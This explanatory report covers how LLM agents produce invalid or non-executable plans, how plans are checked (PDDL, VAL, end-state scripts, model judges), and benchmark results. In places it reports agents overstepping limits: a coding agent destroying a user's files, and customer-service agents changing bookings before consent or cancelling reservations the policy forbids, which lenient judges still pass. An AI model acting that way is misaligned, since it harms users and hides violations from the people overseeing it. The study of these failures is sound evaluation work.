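# Invalid and non-executable plans from LLM agents, and their effect on user trust

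## Plans, actions and what makes a plan valid

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, chooses actions that read or change an environment. The actions may be database queries, computer commands, bookings or payments. Many agents first produce a plan, which is a sequence of actions meant to get from the current state to a goal, and then carry it out. The plan fails if a step turns out to be impossible or forbidden, or if every step succeeds but the goal is not reached. In 2025, for example, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI destroyed a user's files by moving them into a folder that did not exist. Researchers who study LLM agents now borrow exact definitions of these failures from automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models.

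### From a request to an action

Developers do not agree on what counts as an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a broad working definition, an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) uses a narrower one, which requires the system to repeatedly observe its environment, choose an action and adjust to the result. That definition excludes a chatbot that answers once and a fixed script.

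Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the language model only emits a structured request. Other software runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation, where it can shape the next request. A bad request therefore does no harm until that software runs it, so requests can be checked before they run.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, built an everyday assistant in which the whole path from request to action is visible. It ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. One request was to set an alarm for 7:30 every weekday morning, then cancel Thursday's and change it to 8:00 in the evening. The model first wrote a numbered plan of main steps, with up to two levels of detail beneath them. It then turned each main step into a single tool call and filled in its parameters. Because each main step yields only one call, a step that describes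 two actions may lose one of them.

*GABench* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents that analyse graphs, formalises a similar procedure. Given a request *x*, the agent draws a plan *P* = (*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) from the model's probability distribution *p*_θ(· | *x*). It then draws the output of each sub-task, *y*ⱼ, from *p*_θ(· | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ⱼ₋₁, *p*ⱼ), which depends on the request, the earlier outputs and the current step of the plan. Neither formula tests whether a step is possible. The plan is probable text given the request, which is some evidence that it will work, and fairly strong evidence if the model is good, but no guarantee. A classical planner, a search program that uses no language model, instead builds its plans action by action, applying the rules of the task.

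### States, actions and preconditions

Whether a plan works depends on the world it is for, so the definitions begin with a description of that world. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use the standard one. A planning task has five parts:

- *S*, the states, or ways the world can be;
- *A*, the actions;
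- γ, the transition function, which takes a state and an action and gives the state that results;
- *s*₀, the starting state;
- *G*, the goal states, a subset of *S*.

The transition function γ is partial, meaning it gives no result for some pairs of state and action. An action *a* is applicable in a state *s* exactly when γ(*s*, *a*) has a value.

In practice nobody lists the states one by one. Twenty yes-or-no facts already make more than a million combinations. Planning researchers instead treat a state as the set of facts that hold in it, and describe each action by what it needs and what it alters. In the notation of *Inspire or Predict?* (2025), an action has preconditions pre(*a*), facts it adds, add(*a*), and facts it deletes, del(*a*). It is applicable when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the new state is then

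γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

An action changes only the facts listed in its effects. Action descriptions are usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and VAL is the standard program for checking plans against them.

Let π = ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*_T⟩ be a plan, and let *s*ₜ = γ(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ) be the state after action *a*ₜ, beginning from the starting state *s*₀. The plan is executable if each action *a*ₜ is applicable in the preceding state *s*ₜ₋₁. It is valid if it is executable and its final state *s*_T is a goal state. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) uses the same two-part test. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) uses "plan" only for sequences that reach the goal, which would make "invalid plan" a contradiction. The wider sense is more useful for describing the output of language models.

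A valid plan must also respect every stated constraint. Constraints can be written into the goal or into preconditions, which cover what is allowed as well as what is possible. If contagious patients may occupy only isolation beds, then "this is an isolation bed" becomes a precondition of moving such a patient. A plan that moves the patient to an ordinary bed is invalid, even though a nurse could physically do it.

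Classical planning is limited by its assumptions that every action has one known outcome, that nothing else changes the world in the meantime, and that the description is complete. A plan is valid only relative to that description, so a valid plan can still fail on the ward if the description leaves out a broken lift.

### One patient and two beds

This example illustrates the definitions using rules from a hospital domain that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote for their tests. A patient who needs isolation is in bed A, a clean ordinary bed. Bed B is an isolation bed, empty but dirty. Both beds belong to the patient's ward and are in service. The goal is to have the patient in bed B and both beds clean.

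Two actions matter here. Transferring the patient from A to B requires that the patient is in A and that B is clean, free and suitable for isolation. Afterwards the patient is in B, B is no longer free, and A is dirty. Cleaning a bed requires that the bed is dirty, and leaves it clean and free. These are the facts at the start and after each step of the plan "clean B, transfer, clean A":

| Point in the plan | Patient | Bed A | Bed B |
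|---|---|---|---|
| Start | in A | clean, occupied | dirty, empty |
| After cleaning B | in A | clean, occupied | clean, free |
| After the transfer | in B | dirty, empty | clean, occupied |
| After cleaning A | in B | clean, free | clean, occupied |

Suppose the agent tries to transfer the patient immediately. B is dirty in the starting state, so a precondition of the transfer is false and the transition function gives no next state. The plan is not executable, and the facts stay as they are in the top row.

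Suppose instead that it cleans B and then transfers the patient. Each action is applicable when the agent reaches it, so the plan is executable. But the plan ends at the third row, where bed A is dirty, so it is invalid. The request didn't mention that bed A was dirty because it only became dirty after the transfer. An agent has to keep track of how its own actions change the world, as well as what the user told it.

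Cleaning bed B, transferring the patient and then cleaning bed A is a valid plan. It leads to the last row, where every part of the goal holds. Of the six possible orders for these three actions, only this one is executable, since bed A cannot be cleaned before it is dirty.

One more action would complete the two-step plan, but other executable plans make the goal unreachable. Under these rules, for example, an agent could clean B and then discharge the patient. Both steps are applicable, but the hospital admits only patients who are waiting, and no action returns a discharged patient to the waiting list.

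Some tasks have no valid plan. If B were an ordinary bed, the task would be unsolvable, because no action in the domain could turn B into an isolation bed. The right answer to such a task is to say that it has no valid plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made ten of their 50 test tasks unsolvable, mostly by small changes such as removing the only truck in the city where a parcel has to arrive.

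### Validity, quality and plausibility

A valid plan need not be a good one. After cleaning A, the agent could take the bed out of service and put it straight back, making a valid plan of five actions where three are enough. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues measure this by dividing the length of the shortest valid plan by the plan's own length, which gives 3/5, or 0.6, for the wasteful version. Where actions have different costs, the usual measure is total cost, and a plan with the lowest possible total cost is optimal. These comparisons make sense only among valid plans, so the two-step plan is not better for being shorter than any valid plan for the task.

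Plausibility is a separate property that concerns how a plan reads to a person. The plan "Move the patient to the isolation bed, then clean both beds" is fluent and mentions every part of the goal, but it fails at the first step. A reader who checks that the right things appear in the plan, without tracking the facts from step to step, will probably accept it.

Checking only the final result can also mislead. If hospital software enforced no rules, it would let the transfer to the dirty bed go through, and staff might then clean both beds. The end state would match that of the valid plan, so a test that checks only the end state would count this as a success, even though a patient who needed isolation had lain in a dirty bed.

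### Offline and online planning

In offline planning, the agent writes the whole plan from the task description alone before taking any action, so an invalid plan can still be discarded without consequence. In online planning, the agent acts, observes and decides in turn, and the plan to be judged is the sequence of changes it actually made. By the time an error is discovered, the earlier steps have already taken effect.

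In return, online agents can check the environment before they act. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues distinguish calls that inspect the environment from calls that change it. An agent unsure about bed B can first query its condition without changing anything. The researchers also prove that working online is in principle never harder than working offline if the tools reveal the full task and the agent may make enough calls, because the agent can gather the task description, write a complete plan and then follow it. Whether real agents do this has to be tested empirically.

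### Trust, reliance and calibration

Validity is a property of the plan, while trust is held by the person who must decide what to do with it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the agent's plan or letting it run unsupervised. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it, since an operator may trust an automatic system and still have no time to switch it on.

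Usage data show why trust and reliance need separate measures. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. This increase in reliance may reflect growing trust, but Anthropic points out that users may simply be changing a default setting that doesn't suit them. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they did not trust it blindly.

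Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do; trust beyond that is overtrust, and trust short of it is distrust. He and colleagues apply the idea to single plans. A user scores 1 for trusting a plan that experts gave the top rating or distrusting one they rated lower, and 0 otherwise. This standard is stricter, because a user can correctly believe that an agent's plans are right four times in five and still not know which ones are wrong. Three of the six plans in the study by He and colleagues were correct as generated, so a user who trusted all six, or none, would have been calibrated half the time. Below, calibrated trust has this stricter sense of trusting the plans that are right and distrusting those that are wrong.

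A lapse in calibration does more harm in some fields than in others. Here, a "high-validity domain" is a field with little tolerance for invalid plans, because one invalid step can cause serious or irreversible harm. The main examples are medicine, spaceflight and military planning. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) uses the similar phrase "high-validity environment" differently, to mean a setting with stable links between cues and outcomes, from which people can learn sound intuitions.

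## How a plan is checked

Researchers must know whether a plan was valid before they can judge whether a user was right to trust it. The most exact method is to use a validator, a program that simulates the plan step by step against a formal description of the task. But many agents work in settings that nobody has described formally, such as customer service or web browsing. In these settings, researchers use scripts that inspect the result, or a second language model that reviews the record of the agent's actions. Each method misses different errors, so the same run can pass one check and fail another.

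### Describing a task in PDDL

A validator needs a machine-readable description of the task. In classical planning, this is nearly always written in PDDL, which dates from 1998. A PDDL description consists of two files. The domain file defines the types of objects, the facts that can be true of them, and the actions. The problem file lists the objects in a particular task and gives the starting facts and the goal, so many tasks can share one domain file.

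This is the action of cleaning a bed, slightly simplified from the hospital domain of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues:

```
(:action clean
  :parameters (?x - bed)
  :precondition (and (dirty ?x) (not (blocked ?x)))
  :effect (and (free ?x) (not (dirty ?x))))
```

Here `?x` stands for any bed. The action is applicable if the bed is dirty and nobody has blocked it, for instance for maintenance. Its effects add the fact that the bed is free and delete the fact that it is dirty. For the patient who needs isolation, the problem file would name beds A and B, include `(dirty B)` among the starting facts, and state the goal that the patient is in B and neither bed is dirty. The file lists only the facts that are true at the start, and the validator treats all others as false, including any true fact the writer forgot to list.

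### Simulating the plan

Given the two files and a plan, a validator works as follows:

1. Read the files and the plan. Reject the plan if it names an unknown action or object, or an object of the wrong kind.
2. Set the current state to the starting facts.
3. Take the next action and test its preconditions in the current state. If any is false, report the plan as invalid.
4. Apply the action's effects, which gives a new current state.
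5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no actions remain.
6. Test the goal in the final state. The plan is valid if the goal holds and invalid if it does not.

The checker in *LexiCon* (2025), a set of planning tasks with extra constraints, also compares each valid plan with the best possible one and labels it optimal or suboptimal.

The standard validator, VAL, began as a tool for a competition between planning programs, where it checked several thousand plans. In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe three levels of detail in the tool's reports. The simplest setting reports only that a plan has failed, and the verbose setting identifies the actions that failed. Since only one of an action's many preconditions may be false, VAL can also give repair advice, which lists the facts that would have to change. If the agent tries to transfer the patient straight away, the advice would be that bed B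 must be free and not dirty.

This advice identifies facts to change, but not the actions that would change them. The tool's page, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, gives an example in which a rule allows Bob to read a book if he has it and it is open, or if it is not worth reading. Bob has a worthwhile book, but it is closed. VAL's advice is to make it true that the book is open or false that it is worth reading. Either change would satisfy the rule, but Bob can make only the first.

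Language model researchers have adopted VAL. According to *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), most use it to filter out bad plans, guide repairs or clean training data. A developer can also place a validator inside an agent to test each action before it runs.

### Why checking is easier than finding

Checking a plan of *T* actions takes at most *T* rounds of testing and updating, and each round involves only the facts that one action mentions. In the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the task that needs the most actions can be solved in 63, so a validator can check that plan in 63 rounds. Finding the plan is harder. If ten actions were applicable in every state, there would be 10⁶³ sequences of that length. Classical planners avoid trying most of them by estimating how far each state is from the goal, but no estimate works well on every task. Deciding whether a plan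 exists at all is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in the class NP.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) found that a simple exhaustive search with a fixed budget per task could fail even on quite small tasks. They generated 200 tasks in each of seven domains. The search solved 199 in a domain about planetary rovers but only 126 in Blocksworld, where a robot arm stacks blocks. They simulated 1,006 of the plans it found, and all of them worked.

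A validator can confirm that a plan is valid, but it cannot confirm an agent's answer that no valid plan exists. Confirming that answer requires a search of every reachable state or a separate proof. A search that exhausts its budget has not shown that the task is unsolvable.

Checking a plan can also take a lot of computation. Some tasks have only very long solutions, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 30 discs, which takes more than a billion moves. Quantities that change continuously are difficult to check because they can cross a limit between actions. Howey and colleagues used VAL on operations for Beagle 2, a British Mars lander whose battery charged from sunlight while its activities drained it. The charge could fall below the safe minimum after one action and recover before the next, so testing it only when an action started or ended would miss the dip. VAL had to solve equations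 for the charge over the whole interval. When a condition is too complex to verify, VAL has an option to assume that it holds, and a plan that passes this way is valid only if the assumption is true.

### Scripts that inspect the result

The best-known tests of customer-service agents, τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, check the agent's work without a PDDL model. The agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop, follows a written policy and uses tools to change a database. When the conversation ends, a script compares the database with the state it should be in. Some tasks also require the agent to have told the customer certain things.

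A check that looks only at the final state can miss an illegal step. Suppose the policy requires the customer's consent before the agent changes a booking. The agent changes the flight, then asks, and the customer says yes. The database is now identical to the one a correct run would have produced, so the run passes.

Estimates of how often successful runs contain violations depend heavily on what counts as a violation. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues in which 8 to 17% of the calls that changed the airline database broke the policy even though the final state was correct. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found violations in 27 to 78% of successful runs, depending on the model and the domain. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, all of which now have successors. They counted false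 statements to the customer as well as forbidden actions, and used GPT-5 as the judge, although they also analysed 131 cases by hand.

The highest figure comes from *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which reports at least one violation in 48 of the 58 runs with a perfect score (83%). The agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model. Across all its runs, the most common violation was sending the customer text in the same message as a tool call. This breaks a stated constraint, so the run is strictly invalid, but it would rarely hurt anyone. The figure of 8 to 17% is the most relevant of the three for estimating how often agents take forbidden actions that an end-state script misses, though it is a share of calls and the other two are shares of runs.

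Scripts can also be wrong about the end state. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks whose definitions omitted legitimate ways to proceed, and others that agents passed by accident because of how the simulated customer behaved.

One remedy is to add a list of rules and test every step against it. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) defines a stricter kind of success this way. Let *S* be 1 if the run τ reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and let ν(τ) be the number of forbidden changes that actually took effect. Valid success is then

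*S*ᵛ = *S* · **1**[ν(τ) = 0],

where **1**[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if not. A forbidden request that the software refuses does not count against the agent, because it changed nothing.

A list of rules covers only what its writer thought of. Im tested one of the simplest possible rules, which checks whether the agent changed the database when, and only when, the task called for it. This rule catches an agent that cancels a reservation when it should have refused, but it would not catch one that cancels the wrong reservation when some cancellation was due. Applying the rule also requires knowing in advance what the task called for, which a company serving real customers usually doesn't know.

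### Language models as judges

When a task has no reference answer, developers often give the record of a run to a language model and ask it whether the agent did well. Researchers do the same for plans that no validator can parse. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,209 planning tasks that involve text, images and video. Its judge, Gemini 3 Pro, marks each plan as correct or incorrect, grades it and sorts its errors into six types.

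The best-known weakness of such judges is leniency. In an example from Im, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends pleasantly, and the judge passes the run. The judge's consistency was no evidence of its accuracy. Across 2,160 runs on τ²-bench, it gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases but agreed with the end-state script in only 56.2%, when a coin toss would have agreed in about half.

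The script can also make mistakes, so two people independently labelled 120 of the runs. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. Im's simple rule caught all 11, but the judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the set-up. Giving the judge the policy or the complete transcript did not help. A stronger model passed 6 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs. Eleven cases is a small sample, but a judge that misses nearly all of them is unsuited to finding this kind of error.

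Judges can also reject valid plans. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two models could tell if plans from a standard planning test were valid, with the whole task described in the prompt. GPT-4o was right 80% of the time. It rejected about a third of the valid plans, but 97% of the plans it accepted were valid. GPT-5, which is newer but also no longer current, was right 99.6% of the time. A good model can therefore come close to a validator's accuracy on fully described tasks of this kind.

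A model judge is less accurate when it has to work out what happened. In *As Expected?* (2026), the small model Qwen3.6-Flash had to decide whether an action's result matched what the agent had expected. It was right in 202 of 232 easy cases (87%) but only 44 of 68 hard ones (65%), where it had to interpret how objects had changed. A validator works out those changes mechanically. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), a model judge agreed with the paper's authors on 41 of 50 checks of individual steps and 43 of 50 final verdicts.

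Sun and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro, acting as a judge, with human annotators on 720 samples and found 92% agreement. But the judge had reference answers, which are rare in live use, so it may do worse there.

A judge can agree with experts on most plans and still miss the invalid ones. If 90% of plans are valid, a judge that passes every plan will agree with the experts 90% of the time but catch no invalid plans. For safety, the share of invalid plans that a judge catches is more informative than its overall agreement with experts, as long as the share of valid plans it rejects is also reported.

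### Measures of planning

Researchers summarise the results with a few standard measures, whichever method they use to check the plans. Suppose an agent attempts *n* = 40 solvable tasks and *m* = 10 unsolvable ones, each once. For the solvable tasks, it writes *e* = 30 executable plans, of which *v* = 24 are valid. It produces *c* = 21 of the valid plans within the time limit. It wrongly declares *a* = 1 solvable task unsolvable, and correctly identifies *d* = 2 of the unsolvable ones. *L* is the length of a valid plan, and *L*\* is the length of the shortest valid plan for the same task.

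| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Executability rate | *e* / *n* | 30/40 = 75% |
| Success rate | *v* / *n* | 24/40 = 60% |
| Coverage | *c* / *n* | 21/40 = 52.5% |
| Length ratio | *L*\* / *L* | 0.5 for a plan twice as long as necessary |
| Detection of unsolvable tasks | *d* / *m* | 2/10 = 20% |
| False abstention | *a* / *n* | 1/40 = 2.5% |

Executability alone is a weak measure, because an empty plan is always executable. The difference between the executability and success rates is how often the agent's actions were all possible but did not achieve the goal. Coverage comes from research on classical planners, which often reports it as the number of tasks solved within fixed time and memory limits. Detection and false abstention rates have to be read together, because an agent that called every task unsolvable would score 100% on both.

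The average length ratio depends on which plans are counted as well as on the formula. In the example, suppose 20 of the 24 valid plans are as short as possible and the other four are twice as long as necessary. The average is then 22/24, or 0.92, over the valid plans, but 22/40, or 0.55, over all 40 plans if each failure counts as zero.

In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write PDDL problem files, then measured how many of the readable files a classical planner could solve. Llama 3.1-8B, a small and old model, was tested without special training, and 76.3% of its files were readable. The planner could solve 9.7% of those, or about 7% of all the files the model wrote.

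All of these measures describe one attempt at each task, and an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time.

### When the description is wrong

A validator checks a plan against a description of the world, and that description may contain mistakes. The cleaning action shown earlier, like the original, does not require the bed to be empty. This is harmless as long as beds become dirty only when patients leave them, which is how the other actions in the hospital domain work. But if a task started with a patient in a dirty bed, an agent could clean the bed, which would mark it as free, and then admit a second patient to it. The validator would accept this plan. A precondition that the bed be empty would prevent the error, but somebody has to notice that it is missing.

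An omission in a PDDL file can also make a good plan look impossible. Jiang and colleagues describe a delivery task for which a model wrote a file with the right package, truck, starting point and destination, but left out a connection between two places. The file was readable, but the truck could not move, so the task was unsolvable. A validator using that file would reject a plan that would work on the real roads.

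Such errors become more likely as language models write more of the descriptions. Ramani and colleagues had GPT-5 translate each plan and its task into a formal model, which a separate program then checked. The program could not process 7% of the translations, and its verdicts on the rest were right 96% of the time, compared with 99.6% when GPT-5 judged the plans directly. The program applies its rules exactly, but only to the translation, and some translations passed the check without fully reflecting what the original plan was meant to do.

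Some requirements never enter a formal description. Howey and colleagues note that real goals may be political, ambiguous, secret or liable to change, and that no planning language can express them. In their work on space operations, people therefore wrote and revised the plans, and VAL checked the parts that the model covered.

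## How often language models write valid plans from a complete description

Planning is easiest when the prompt describes every action, the starting state and the goal, and the model writes the whole plan offline. Missing information then cannot explain a failure. In 2023 GPT-4, then the strongest model available, wrote valid plans for about one such task in eight. In 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro solved two thirds of a much harder set, slightly more than the best classical planner in the comparison. Three newer models have since made 960 attempts each at a sliding puzzle and solved it every time. Researchers have argued throughout about whether such scores reflect planning or memory, which matters to anyone who wants to use a model on a task unlike those in its training data.

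### PlanBench and the first results

Much of the early evidence comes from Arizona State University, where Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues developed a set of test tasks called PlanBench in 2022. Their best-known results are in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used fixed templates to translate tasks from PDDL into English. They gave the model the rules of the domain, in some runs one solved example, and then the task. Another template translated the model's answer back into PDDL, and VAL checked the plan. The researchers wanted an automatic check because human readers tend to judge plausible plans leniently.

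These are GPT-4's results with English prompts:

| Domain | With one example | Without an example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 206 of 600 (34%) | 210 of 600 (35%) |
| Logistics (parcels, trucks and planes) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 15 of 200 (7.5%) |
| Blocksworld with misleading names | 26 of 600 (4%) | 1 of 600 (0.2%) |
| Blocksworld with random names | 12 of 600 (2%) | 0 of 600 (0%) |

The paper is often quoted as finding that about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid on average. That is also the mean of the eight percentages in the table, half of which come from tasks with scrambled names. The mean for the ordinary versions alone is 23%. Both figures are higher than the average of about 3% that Valmeekam and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper, from before GPT-4's release.

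The Blocksworld tasks had only three to five blocks. Of 50 people given one task each, 39 (78%) wrote a valid plan. Extra training helped the models only a little. After training on 1,000 solved Blocksworld tasks, GPT-3 solved 122 of the 600 test tasks (20%).

Many of GPT-4's plans were far from valid. Valmeekam and colleagues re-marked its Blocksworld plans under more lenient rules, which ignored all preconditions and never let an action delete a fact. About 39% of the plans still failed, which under these rules means that they lacked an action needed to achieve some part of the goal.

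### What happens when the symbols are renamed

The scrambled versions of Blocksworld became the most disputed part of this work. In the misleading version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and a block on the table has the property "planet". The preconditions and effects stay the same, so a classical planner solves the renamed task the same way as the original. GPT-4 solved 210 tasks with the original names but only one with the misleading names.

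Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes came from matching familiar patterns rather than from reasoning about the rules. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), a position paper from the same group, calls the process approximate retrieval of plans and proposes pairing a model with outside programs that check its output.

Rules about feasting and attacking are harder for anyone to follow, so a lower score on them does not prove that the model was only recalling plans on the ordinary version. But if unfamiliar words were the whole problem, a translation should have solved it. When the group later included the translation back to ordinary Blocksworld in the prompt, GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the tasks, which supports the sceptics' view of that model.

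Debnath and colleagues measured the effect of names in smaller steps, renaming 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the symbols in 40 small Blocksworld tasks. Qwen 2.5-72B, a model much older than their October 2026 paper, solved 27 tasks with the original names and 16 with every name replaced. Forty tasks are too few to say much about the steps in between. The model never declined to answer, so every additional failure was an invalid plan.

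The same researchers found that the difficulty built into a task's rules is easy to estimate. A decades-old method, which ignores the facts that actions delete, accurately ranked tasks by the length of their shortest plan, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 across three domains. A developer can therefore predict how long a plan a task will need with fairly little computation, but that prediction doesn't show whether the model can handle the task's vocabulary. This could be a problem for an agent that has to work with a company's internal codes and abbreviations.

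### The first reasoning models

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in a long intermediate text before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested it on PlanBench in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. It solved 587 of the 600 Blocksworld tasks (97.8%), while the best earlier model had solved 62.6%. It solved 52.8% of the tasks with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random names. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, found a similar gap in Logistics, where o1-preview solved 94% of the ordinary tasks and 52% of the renamed ones.

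The group had described earlier models as approximate retrievers, but these results led it to call o1 an approximate reasoner. It still did not consider o1 reliable. On 110 larger Blocksworld tasks, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions, o1-preview solved only 23.6%, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28 actions. o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 tasks and took 40 seconds on an ordinary small task. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all the small tasks in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

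The researchers also made 100 of the small tasks unsolvable by adding an impossible condition to the goal. With ordinary names, o1-preview correctly identified 27 of them, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19, and wrote a full but invalid plan for the other 54. Earlier models had generally identified none. o1-preview also made a new kind of error, wrongly declaring 11.5% of the solvable tasks impossible when the names were random. The model is now several generations old, but its results show that a model can be nearly perfect on solvable tasks and still write plans for most of the impossible ones.

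### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models on four puzzles: Blocksworld, the Tower of Hanoi, a checkers puzzle and a river crossing. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, none of which is current. The researchers could increase the size of each puzzle step by step, and a simulator checked every move.

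Each model's accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then fell to almost zero. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although most runs were far below the limit of 64,000 tokens (word fragments). The researchers expected that giving a model the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi would help, since it then only had to follow the steps, but the failures began at about the same puzzle size. Solution length alone did not explain the errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong after about four in the river crossing puzzle, even in a version that takes only 11 moves.

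Critics soon found faults in the test. The Tower of Hanoi with *N* discs takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, and Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that a model needs about ten tokens to write each move. By that estimate, twelve discs take about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000, so no model could have written out the solution for thirteen within the token limit. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 discs and reported very high accuracy, though from only a few trials.

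The river crossing puzzle had a more serious fault. In it, *N* actors and their *N* agents must cross in a boat that holds *k* people, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the puzzle has a solution only if *k* ≥ 4 or *N* ≤ 2*k* − 1. The Apple researchers used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs, which makes every version with six or more pairs unsolvable. They counted models as failing these versions, so even a model that correctly said there was no solution would have been marked wrong.

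Neither objection accounts for all the failures. Most models' accuracy collapsed before nine discs, at sizes where the full answer would take fewer than 3,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write, citing an output in which a model said it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the river crossing with three pairs and a boat for two, which is solvable according to the formula, since 3 ≤ 2 × 2 − 1.

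The program for the Tower of Hanoi is also weak evidence of planning, because it is a standard textbook exercise. But writing a program is a practical workaround for an agent that can run code. The Apple results are therefore good evidence that these particular models wrote invalid plans for fairly small puzzles, but poor evidence of a permanent limit, as results from newer models soon showed.

### Language models against classical planners

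Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp made the most informative comparison so far in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025), which they expanded in 2026 to cover newer models. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some were far larger than those in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, and the longest plan found by the classical planner LAMA had 1,438 actions.

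Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a short checklist, which included the conditions for a valid plan. VAL checked the results. In the 2026 version, the main scores are:

| Planner | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 of 360 (68%) | 231 of 360 (64%) |
| Best classical planner | 234 of 360 (65%) | unaffected by names |
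| GPT-5 | 205 of 360 (57%) | 152 of 360 (42%) |

Both language models now have successors. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more tasks than the best classical planner, and three fewer when the names were random. More strikingly, renaming now matters little. The claim that language models can't plan without familiar words was reasonable for GPT-4, which lost nearly all its Blocksworld successes to renaming in 2023. It is wrong for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost only 14 tasks, or 6%, compared with about a quarter of the total for GPT-5.

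Corrêa and colleagues also report several valid plans of more than 500 actions from the 2025 models, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning models must fail on long problems.

The totals hide large differences between domains. This table compares GPT-5 with LAMA, which solved 204 tasks overall and so was almost level with it:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
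|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 |

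GPT-5 solved 50 more tasks than LAMA in Childsnack and Spanner combined and 49 fewer in the other six domains, so its total depends heavily on those two. In Spanner, it is enough to follow the simple rule of picking up every spanner on the way to the gate. A model that applies this rule can write a long valid plan with hardly any search. Sokoban has no comparable shortcut, because one bad push can trap a box permanently.

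It therefore matters whether a domain appeared in the model's training data. On a new task, the model can't recall a particular plan, but it can still recall a strategy for the whole domain. All eight domains come from a public competition, and Corrêa and colleagues found signs that the model recognised them. Renaming may not prevent this, since the pattern of preconditions and effects stays the same. Recognition doesn't make a plan for a Blocksworld problem any less valid, but scores from famous domains probably overstate how well the model would plan for a hospital with its own rules about beds.

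Language models are also far more expensive to run than LAMA. The 2025 experiments cost about $100 for GPT-5 and $9 for DeepSeek R1. LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, whereas DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more. LAMA had a 30-minute limit on each task, and a longer limit might have raised its score.

### Invalid plans and missing answers

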